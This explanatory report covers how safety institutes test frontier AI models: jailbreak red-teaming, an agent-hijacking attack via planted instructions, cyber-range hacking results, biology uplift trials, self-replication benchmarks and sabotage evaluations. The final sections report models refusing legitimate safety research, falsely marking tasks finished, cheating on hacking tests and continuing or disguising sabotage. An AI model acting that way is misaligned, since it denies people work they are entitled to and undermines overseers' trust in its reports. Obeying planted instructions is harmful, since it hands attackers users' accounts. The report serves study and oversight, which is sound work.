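The contrast is partly due to the test, because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat its earlier models. The company took half of the prompts from a source it had not used in training, to check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. About one in twelve hacking prompts still got through Astra's own refusals, and the other layers of protection would have had to catch them.

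OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks in Astra, and none found one that met the company's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the work. For hacking, OpenAI judged that ability by whether the jailbroken model could still build working attacks on a standard set of software flaws. A jailbreak that produced only a few forbidden answers might not have counted.

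OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software. The company says it has added protections against them and is still testing these. It doesn't say whether any of the jailbreaks was universal, but it thinks universal ones probably exist for any model of this type, and it calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models".

The institutes have published nothing comparable. OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards includes no results from UK AISI or CAISI. UK AISI tested the model before release, but its red team's list of posts, which runs to late November 2026, includes only one about Astra, and that post covers attacks the model carried out without permission in simulations. Astra may be much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, as OpenAI claims, but no government tester has publicly confirmed this.

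OpenAI relies on access limits as well as refusals. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it would at first open the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and later to more people who defend computer systems. Accounts it considers risky get a version that refuses more.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra for OpenAI and found that it refused more harmful requests than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but also more harmless ones. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

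### What happens after testers find a hole

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) is the fullest public account of test results leading to repairs. It is the company's own upbeat version of events, but it includes enough detail to show how the process works.

UK AISI started testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack again. The two teams met about once a week.

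UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, others to fix how it enforced its policies, and others to further train its classifiers, the programs that sort harmful content from harmless. UK AISI also found gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI closed some of them. The company kept the institute's universal jailbreaks to test whether later versions of its monitors did better.

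According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks near the end of the work, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary user who did the same would probably have lost their account before finishing.

CAISI's work with the company dealt with a different danger, agent hijacking. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, a hijacking makes the user the victim. An agent that reads web pages, emails or files may fail to distinguish their text from its user's instructions. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in something the agent is likely to read, as in the international network's tests of fraud and leaks. If the agent obeys, the attacker can use whatever the user has given the agent access to, such as an inbox or a bank account.

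CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and a computer on a person's behalf, and later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. Its staff first believed that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit, but then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

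CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI or any criminal use of the flaws, and it doesn't estimate how many users they had exposed.

Defences against hijacking seem to have improved since then. In an internal test that OpenAI reported for Astra, the share of planted instructions that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold, to 0.21%. At that rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would still have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

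On 13 September 2025, UK AISI published its own post on its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute later attributed improvements in biological safeguards to new layers of defence, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations as they happen, and to companies' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

Independent retesting is the least certain part of the process. In the biology work, each round of attacks tested the previous round of repairs. For GPT-5.5, UK AISI tried to check the final version but couldn't. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a protection and tests again, but the company is then checking its own repair. A fix can stop the exact attack in a report and still miss a similar one, so a second attempt by the people who found the flaw is better evidence than the developer's assurance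 that it has been fixed.

### Are the testers a fair stand-in for attackers?

The main objection to all these findings is that few criminals have the skill or access of UK AISI's red team. Its members are professionals at breaking AI systems, and in the 2025 biology work they had help that no outsider gets. OpenAI gave them versions of its models with some protections removed and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. They could also see unreleased safeguards, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures they found would be much harder for a malicious user to discover.

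The objection is right that we can't infer from a specialist's seven hours how long a criminal would take. UK AISI's published comparison also doesn't state how much inside access its testers had for either system. If they had a lot, an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer. The loss of the ban system also matters because a real attacker who keeps setting off warnings may have to start again with a new account.

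The attacks on weaker systems did not depend on inside knowledge, though. The jailbreaks used in May 2024 were basic, and the 10-minute bypass relied on a publicly known weakness. At the end of 2025, widely accessible methods still worked on some recent models.

The argument for giving testers privileged access to the stronger systems is that they have only days or weeks, whereas attackers as a group have as long as the product is on sale. In those days or weeks, a few specialists who can see why an attack failed will find more weaknesses than they would by guessing. OpenAI makes the same argument about the private testers it hired for Astra, who could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. Some of the attackers that governments worry about most, such as foreign intelligence services, also have experts.

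One skilled person can find a universal jailbreak and pass it to criminals who could never have found it themselves, and it will keep working until the developer notices and blocks it. The company behind a hosted product like ChatGPT can watch for this and respond, but the developer of an open-weight model can't ban users or fix copies that people have already downloaded.

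## How well do the models carry out cyberattacks in tests?

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI model had carried out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish without human help, which no model had done before. By December, two newer models had broken into a simulated network with much stronger protection. In both cases, the testers told the models to attack, and no humans defended the networks.

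### Short tasks and simulated networks

UK AISI measures models' hacking ability partly with a suite of capture-the-flag tasks. Each tests a narrow skill, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI grades the tasks by the level of skill a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert. An expert-level task typically requires more than ten years' experience.

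UK AISI found that the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while many of the institute's older tests allowed only 2.5 million, so the higher limit may explain some of the rise.

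A capture-the-flag task leaves out much of what makes a real break-in difficult. An intruder in a company's network may have to move between many computers, collect passwords and keep track of what has worked, over hours or days. UK AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent attempts a multi-step attack. Models did poorly on an early range with nine flags. The institute published results for three of those flags in December 2025, and they show models increasingly finding the easiest of the three but seldom finding the other two.

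The April 2026 result came from a newer range, The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. UK AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. It also counts the steps an agent completes, so even a failed attack gives some information. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment.

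Both ranges are easier than many real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, and the institute has planted weaknesses in it. Nobody watches for intruders, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms on a real network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had gained access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

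### The first complete attacks

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The steps probably differ in difficulty, so 22 steps may not be two-thirds of the work. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

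Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint of the same model, which did better on both ranges. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives the newer checkpoint's results and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Version tested | The Last Ones | 95% confidence interval | Cooling Tower | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Not completed | Before release |
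| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 | After the April results |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | No success reported | Published after release |

UK AISI describes its first round of tests on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, as pre-deployment testing. It received the newer checkpoint after publishing those results, and it isn't clear whether customers ever used that exact version. The institute published its GPT-5.5 results soon after the model's system card came out, so it may have begun testing before release.

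The scores on The Last Ones are only weak evidence of which Mythos checkpoint is better. Their confidence intervals, the ranges of success rates reasonably compatible with each result, overlap from 26% to 65%. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would split those successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The institute would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

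Only the newer checkpoint completed the Cooling Tower range, which is some further evidence of improvement, though weak by itself. If each version had ten attempts and the two were equally capable, all three successes would go to the same version about a fifth of the time.

Three successes in ten attempts show that a model can complete the attack, which was the main question in April, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it would. An attacker could keep trying, although a real company's defenders might notice the first failure and make the next attempt harder.

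GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the cyber ranges. In the joint British and American test in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on hacking, according to UK AISI. The institute also reported that month that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so capturing a flag doesn't always show that a model has the skill the task was meant to test.

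Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. One of their arguments, according to a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, is that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 also had the same score as the first Mythos checkpoint on The Last Ones. But the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about ability, because GPT-5.5's customers face safeguards, real networks often have defenders, and criminals may take time to adopt a new tool. The claim that Mythos was a large advance also doesn't depend only on Anthropic, since UK AISI's scores come from a government tester.

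### How a time horizon works

Ten attempts on one range can't show a trend, so UK AISI tracks progress with its larger set of capture-the-flag tasks. It combines the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The method comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

Every task first needs a human completion time. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. With a logarithm, the step from 10 minutes to 20 counts the same as the step from five hours to ten, because each is a doubling. In its basic form, the curve is:

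p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher value of a means a better chance of success overall, and a higher value of b means that the chance falls faster as tasks get longer. To find the horizon for a chosen success rate p, we solve for t:

log₂ t = (a − ln(p / (1 − p))) / b

Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks that take a person 16 minutes, 50% of those that take 64 minutes and 20% of those that take 256 minutes. A curve with a = 4.16 and b = 0.693 passes through all three points. At 50% success, ln(p / (1 − p)) is zero, so log₂ t = 4.16 / 0.693 = 6, and the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At 80% success, ln(p / (1 − p)) is 1.39, so log₂ t = 4, and the horizon is 2⁴, or 16 minutes. The model's horizon therefore depends on the success rate required.

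UK AISI mostly uses the stricter 80% standard in its 2026 figures. By that measure, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, with up to 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16 minutes refers to how long the tasks take an expert, not how long the model works. The model can't necessarily do everything an expert can do in that time, because models fail at some tasks people finish quickly and easily complete others people find hard. The estimate also applies only to tasks like those in the suite, which cover just some of the skills a real attack needs.

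### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering began to appear.

A horizon that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of about 5.9. The institute's published account of the slower trend went back to early 2023, so the two estimates cover different periods. Growth may have sped up when reasoning models arrived, and an average over the longer period would partly hide this.

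The faster estimate doesn't seem to depend on any one model. When UK AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is equivalent to growth of about 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Because METR uses different tasks, the trend is less likely to be a product of UK AISI's particular tasks, though both estimates rely on the same general method.

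Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than both trends predicted. UK AISI said it was unclear whether the results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

The suite has too few hard tasks to settle this. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and the institute has few timed human results for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit. Because the models failed so rarely on long tasks, it is hard to estimate where they would start to fail, and the upper ends of the confidence intervals are very high. We can be fairly confident that the two models beat the earlier trends, but much less confident about the margin.

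### Why the computing budget changes the score

UK AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. Doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes in the international network's 2025 exercise, but newer models make much better use of extra tokens.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by UK AISI and the AI security company Irregular, examines how agents perform when they can use more tokens. UK AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. A model can only take in a certain amount of text at once, so the software condensed the record of earlier work to let the agent continue. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

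Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at 5.4 points each. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, so further gains soon become expensive to measure. Attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many attackers could afford. Testers pay much more in total because they need many tasks and several attempts at each.

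A score from a capped test is a lower bound because raising the token limit can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. If an agent finds a flag after 12 million tokens, the run counts as a failure in a test that stops at 2.5 million and a success in one that stops at 50 million. Any flag found within the smaller limit is also found within the larger one in the same run. However, this applies to the model's true success rate, and a lucky set of ten attempts can still give a score above that rate.

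The software around a model also affects how well it performs. UK AISI spent two weeks improving one agent's instructions and tools, and its success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the institute's best agent needed about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved version used.

A token cap especially distorts time horizons because it affects the longest tasks most. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, every model would have failed, and the test would not have distinguished a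 model that was nearly able to finish from one that could finish with more time.

For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon from about two hours to about 14. In May the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation from the curve unless the institute had since added longer tasks.

The token budget that testers choose also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. As an illustration, a slope 1.6 times as steep would cut a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months and raise yearly growth from 5.9-fold to about 17-fold, although the 4.7-month estimate covers a different set of models.

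Even 50 million tokens may be too few to show how well a model can perform. McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI examined ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and found that all ten were still improving when they reached that limit. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at a limit of 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low level and the newer Mythos checkpoint at a high one. More tokens alone might therefore not help the Mythos checkpoint much, though a better agent might.

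In those tests, a model received feedback on whether it had succeeded and could try again if it hadn't. This is fairly realistic for hacking, because an intruder can often tell whether an attack has worked.

UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A rising average score can hide these declines, so it may not show whether a model can carry out a particular kind of attack.

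### A network with no planted way in

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, UK AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests that summer, after agents in one test acted against real people. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

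UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. The agent had to take administrative control of the research part of the network without instructions on how to do it.

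Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Their success rates may be below 100%, since any runs that didn't finish aren't counted. The difference between the models is still much more convincing than three successes against six. With just five runs each, a split of all against none would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

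UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured only their capability. When the results came out, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market since September. It isn't clear whether the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before or after its release.

The institute took five months to design, build and secure the range, and the models solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The newspaper reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, so the five-hour figure may be for the fastest run. The median run cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, nearly 30 times the limit in the institute's time-horizon tests. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, at a median cost of $429.

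UK AISI was most struck by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this kind of original research in its earlier ranges. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a better agent, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them.

Help Net Security reported that several features of the test made the attack easier. The designers intended the models to break into the outer computers first, but a configuration mistake let them reach protected parts of the network without doing so. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks.

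Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If so, the network's lack of cloud services and real users doesn't necessarily make the result less worrying for an ordinary company.

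Zero Energy probably differed most from a well-run company in having no one to respond to an attack. Its computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. A competent security team would have had many chances to do both, since the median run lasted more than 15 hours. UK AISI had said in April that it would develop ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

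## What did the tests find in biology, chemistry and self-replication?

By 2025, the best models outscored PhD-level experts on UK AISI's written tests of biology and chemistry. It is much less certain that they help an untrained person succeed in a laboratory, and a randomised trial that tested this directly found no clear benefit.

Most of the public figures come from the December 2025 report in which the institute described its jailbreaks. Here too, the institute mixes tests from before and after release and doesn't say which model got which score.

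### Beating the experts on paper

AISI wrote two private sets of questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, with more than 280 questions in each. They cover general knowledge, laboratory techniques, experimental design and the output of scientific software. The questions are open-ended rather than multiple-choice. For comparison, people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

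The best model scored 60% higher than the experts in AISI's biology tests. The experts scored 38%, so the model scored about 61% (1.6 × 38%). In 2022, models scored 40% below the experts, or about 23%. They passed the expert baseline in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry in the third quarter of that year.

The significance of beating the experts depends on who they were. AISI counted at least four years' work in biosecurity policy, for example, as equivalent to a PhD, and someone with that background may know little about laboratory technique. A broad set of questions also favours a model trained on the literature of many fields over a person who knows one field well. But the choice of experts can't explain the rise in the models' own scores from about 23% to 61%.

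Some of the questions ask for advice on an experiment that has gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on these in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could. The most advanced scored almost 90% higher than the experts, which is a raw score of just under 84% when measured against the biology baseline.

CAISI got a different result in the joint tests of late 2024, when the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly worse than experts at troubleshooting protocols. The two findings are compatible because CAISI used multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark and a different expert baseline. The difference suggests that "better than experts" describes how a model compares with a particular group of people on a particular test.

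The scoring also adds some uncertainty. A set of language models grades the troubleshooting answers, and in the international network's agent tests, such graders were often too lenient. If they give higher marks to the long, fluent answers that language models tend to write, the scores exaggerate the models' lead over human experts. AISI acknowledges that checking its automated graders remains a significant part of its work.

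A harder version of the troubleshooting test adds pictures. The questions imitate a novice who photographs a problem, such as contamination, an instrument reading or bacterial colonies in a dish, and asks for help. On three such tasks, experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%. Until shortly before the report, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would have. Models first beat the experts in mid-2025.

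Models did less well when they had to complete a whole biological design task. With web search and specialist software, they could find DNA sequences in online databases from general instructions, but they struggled to put the pieces together in the right order. The institute still thought this kind of help might cut some design work from weeks to days.

### Which results did anyone check in a laboratory?

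AISI asked models to write protocols, which are step-by-step laboratory instructions, for three tasks, one each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. An automated judge combining two grading models scored each protocol from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component and couldn't work. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and wrote them in seconds, while an expert would need several hours.

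The institute then had a selection of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check their scores. This makes the protocol results more convincing than the question scores, which depend on written answers alone. But the check covered only a selection, so it doesn't show how often a protocol with a passing score would work, or whether a beginner could follow it.

In the institute's internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rate for novices without a model, so we can't tell how much the model helped. The novices who used it most may also have been the most determined, and might have done better anyway.

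### What "4.7 times the odds" means

AISI reports a comparison of written protocols for viral recovery, which means producing live virus in a laboratory. One group of non-experts used frontier models to write a protocol, and another group had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If 20% of people succeed, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175. Dividing the odds by one plus themselves converts them back to a probability, which is 1.175 / 2.175, or 54%. In this example, the success rate rises from 20% to 54%, so success is 2.7 times as likely, not 4.7 times.

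The report doesn't give the success rate of either group, so the rates in this table are only illustrations.

| Success rate with the internet only | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54.0% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 1.6 |

The two measures are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. If half of the internet group had succeeded, "4.7 times as likely" would mean an impossible success rate of 235% for the people with models. The confidence interval needs the same conversion. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, the interval would correspond to a success rate between 41% and 66% for the people with models.

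Even the low end of that range would be a large gain, and the result probably doesn't come from a handful of people. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, an interval this narrow would require at least about 130 protocols from each. However, the study measured whether people could write a plan that the institute judged feasible, and nobody had to carry the plan out.

### What happened when novices did the work

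Hong and colleagues ran the more demanding test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either language models or only the internet. The main outcome was whether a person completed a whole series of tasks. In the language model group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, which corresponds to four of 77 people and five of 76.

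If the 4.7-fold increase in odds seen with written protocols had carried over in full, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 25%. That would be 19 people in the group with models, but only four succeeded. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect that large, at least for these tasks and for models from mid-2025. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, since a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the completion rate only about three times in ten. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

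A better protocol might not lead to a better result. Keeping a culture free of contamination takes practice, even with correct instructions. A beginner may also miss a problem, or describe it too poorly for the model to identify it. The institute's troubleshooting questions leave out much of this difficulty because someone has already noticed and described the problem. And a long procedure can fail at any step, so help with some steps may hardly change the number of people who finish.

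The written results still matter. A person who already has laboratory skills may lack only the plan, and a feasible protocol could be much more useful to them than it was to the novices in the trial. Models that interpret photographs well may also make it easier to describe a problem.

### How to measure uplift properly

CAISI is preparing guidance on studies of this kind. It released a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that an earlier CAISI draft on automated benchmarks described them as less effective when a person works alongside the model, which helps explain why uplift needs separate treatment.

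*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also proposes standards, starting from four kinds of validity that social scientists have long used to judge experiments. Internal validity means that the model caused the result, rather than some other difference between the groups. Researchers usually secure it by assigning participants at random. Statistical validity requires enough participants to separate a real effect from chance, and the laboratory trial was weakest on this criterion. Construct validity requires the outcome to represent what we care about, and a written protocol is a much weaker measure than completed laboratory work. External validity means that the result would hold for other people, models and settings. Both studies are open to doubt here because volunteers may differ from someone who intends harm,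 and models keep changing.

Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, that others should be able to inspect, repeat and verify a study. To do this for the protocol study, an outsider would first need the number of participants and the success rate in each group. Anyone could then replace the illustrative rates in the table with real ones.

The results depend as much on the comparison group as on the group with the model. A novice with a model might do much better than one with no help, but only slightly better than one with a search engine. Both studies here gave the comparison group internet access, which is more realistic than giving it no help. That comparison may become harder to maintain as search engines build in language models.

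For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies about the problems they had met. Emerging solutions include shared libraries of standard tasks, which would let researchers compare studies, and software that tracks model versions. Tracking versions helps because a developer may update a model halfway through a trial, so that early and late participants use different versions.

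### Could a model copy itself?

UK AISI also tests whether a model has the skills to copy itself onto other computers, since a model that had done so might be hard to shut down. It uses the RepliBench benchmark, which breaks the process into separate tasks. In one, the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require of new customers, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. All the tasks are simplified versions of what a model would face in the real world.

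The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures cover 11 of the benchmark's 20 tests, so the trend on the full set could differ.

The tests measure the tasks separately, but a real attempt would have to get through all the stages in order without anyone noticing, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model has a 60% chance of replicating itself. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at the early stages, which involve getting money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy on the new computers and keep their access to them. Suppose a model succeeds at four necessary stages 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% of the time. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 9%. The institute thought that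 the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

The models in these tests were also following the testers' instructions. In December 2025, AISI wrote that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate. This is somewhat reassuring about the models released by then, but more capable models might behave differently, and a person could still instruct a model to copy itself.

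## Do models cheat or sabotage work when institutes test them?

Most of the tests described so far measure what a model can do when told to. UK AISI has also examined what models do unasked. In results published between November 2025 and April 2026, it gave eight models chances to sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case of a model doing so on its own initiative. But when it checked five models for cheating in its hacking tests, it found that all five had tried to cheat.

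### Chances to sabotage safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models as research assistants, including on work meant to make later models safer. If a model secretly did this work badly, later models could be more dangerous without anyone noticing. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025) gives first results for three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work in full and adds OpenAI's GPT-5. Only the Opus 4.5 tests took place before deployment.

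In each scenario, the model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company and has to change, improve or monitor an AI model's behaviour. The testers varied four features of the job.

| Feature | Variants |
|---|---|
| Goal of the research | Safety-related, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or ordinary, such as making it better at maths |
| Method | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor |
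| Model to be changed | The tested model itself or a different one |
| Supervision | Working with a user or alone |

The company and its staff were simulated. Another model, Sonnet 4.5, played the user and made up the tools' output. The tests used UK AISI's adapted version of Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing software. In most scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to get the tested model to "sneakily sabotage the task" without the user noticing. If the tested model refused or said it was in a test, Sonnet 4.5 could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

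Language models then judged whether each run contained sabotage. They flagged a small share of runs, but people read a subset of these and found only false alarms. Usually the tested model had made a poor choice and given a reasonable justification for it. Souly and colleagues don't give the total number of runs. They also had no confirmed example of sabotage to tune the judges on, so it is hard to know how much real sabotage the judges would miss.

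### Open refusals

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. They refused safety-related research much more than ordinary research, but being asked to change themselves made little difference overall. Sometimes they objected to the aim, for example by arguing that a model's self-preservation can be valid. Other times they said an AI system shouldn't help train itself, or that changes this broad needed human approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 rarely or never did.

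When the two models worked alone, they often used a tool to signal that a task was finished when they had not attempted it. After two or three automatic reminders to continue, they sometimes reconsidered and did the work.

Models also refused to help UK AISI's staff with some of their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format the descriptions of these scenarios because the research involved deception. When a researcher wanted to edit test records so that models would describe themselves as being in real use, Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

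An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the company knows the work hasn't been done and can give it to someone else. But a refusal makes the test less informative, since a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it.

### Later models

Refusals had almost disappeared by the next round of tests, which UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* described on 27 April 2026. The institute tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 297 scenarios where the models worked alone. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, and the institute again found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models.

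A new test was less reassuring, because three of the four models sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way. The testers used a separate model to write realistic records of an assistant sabotaging its work. They cut the records off at various points and had the tested model carry on as if it had taken the earlier steps itself. A well-behaved model would point out the sabotage and correct it.

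| Model | Continued the sabotage | Disguised it, where the record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
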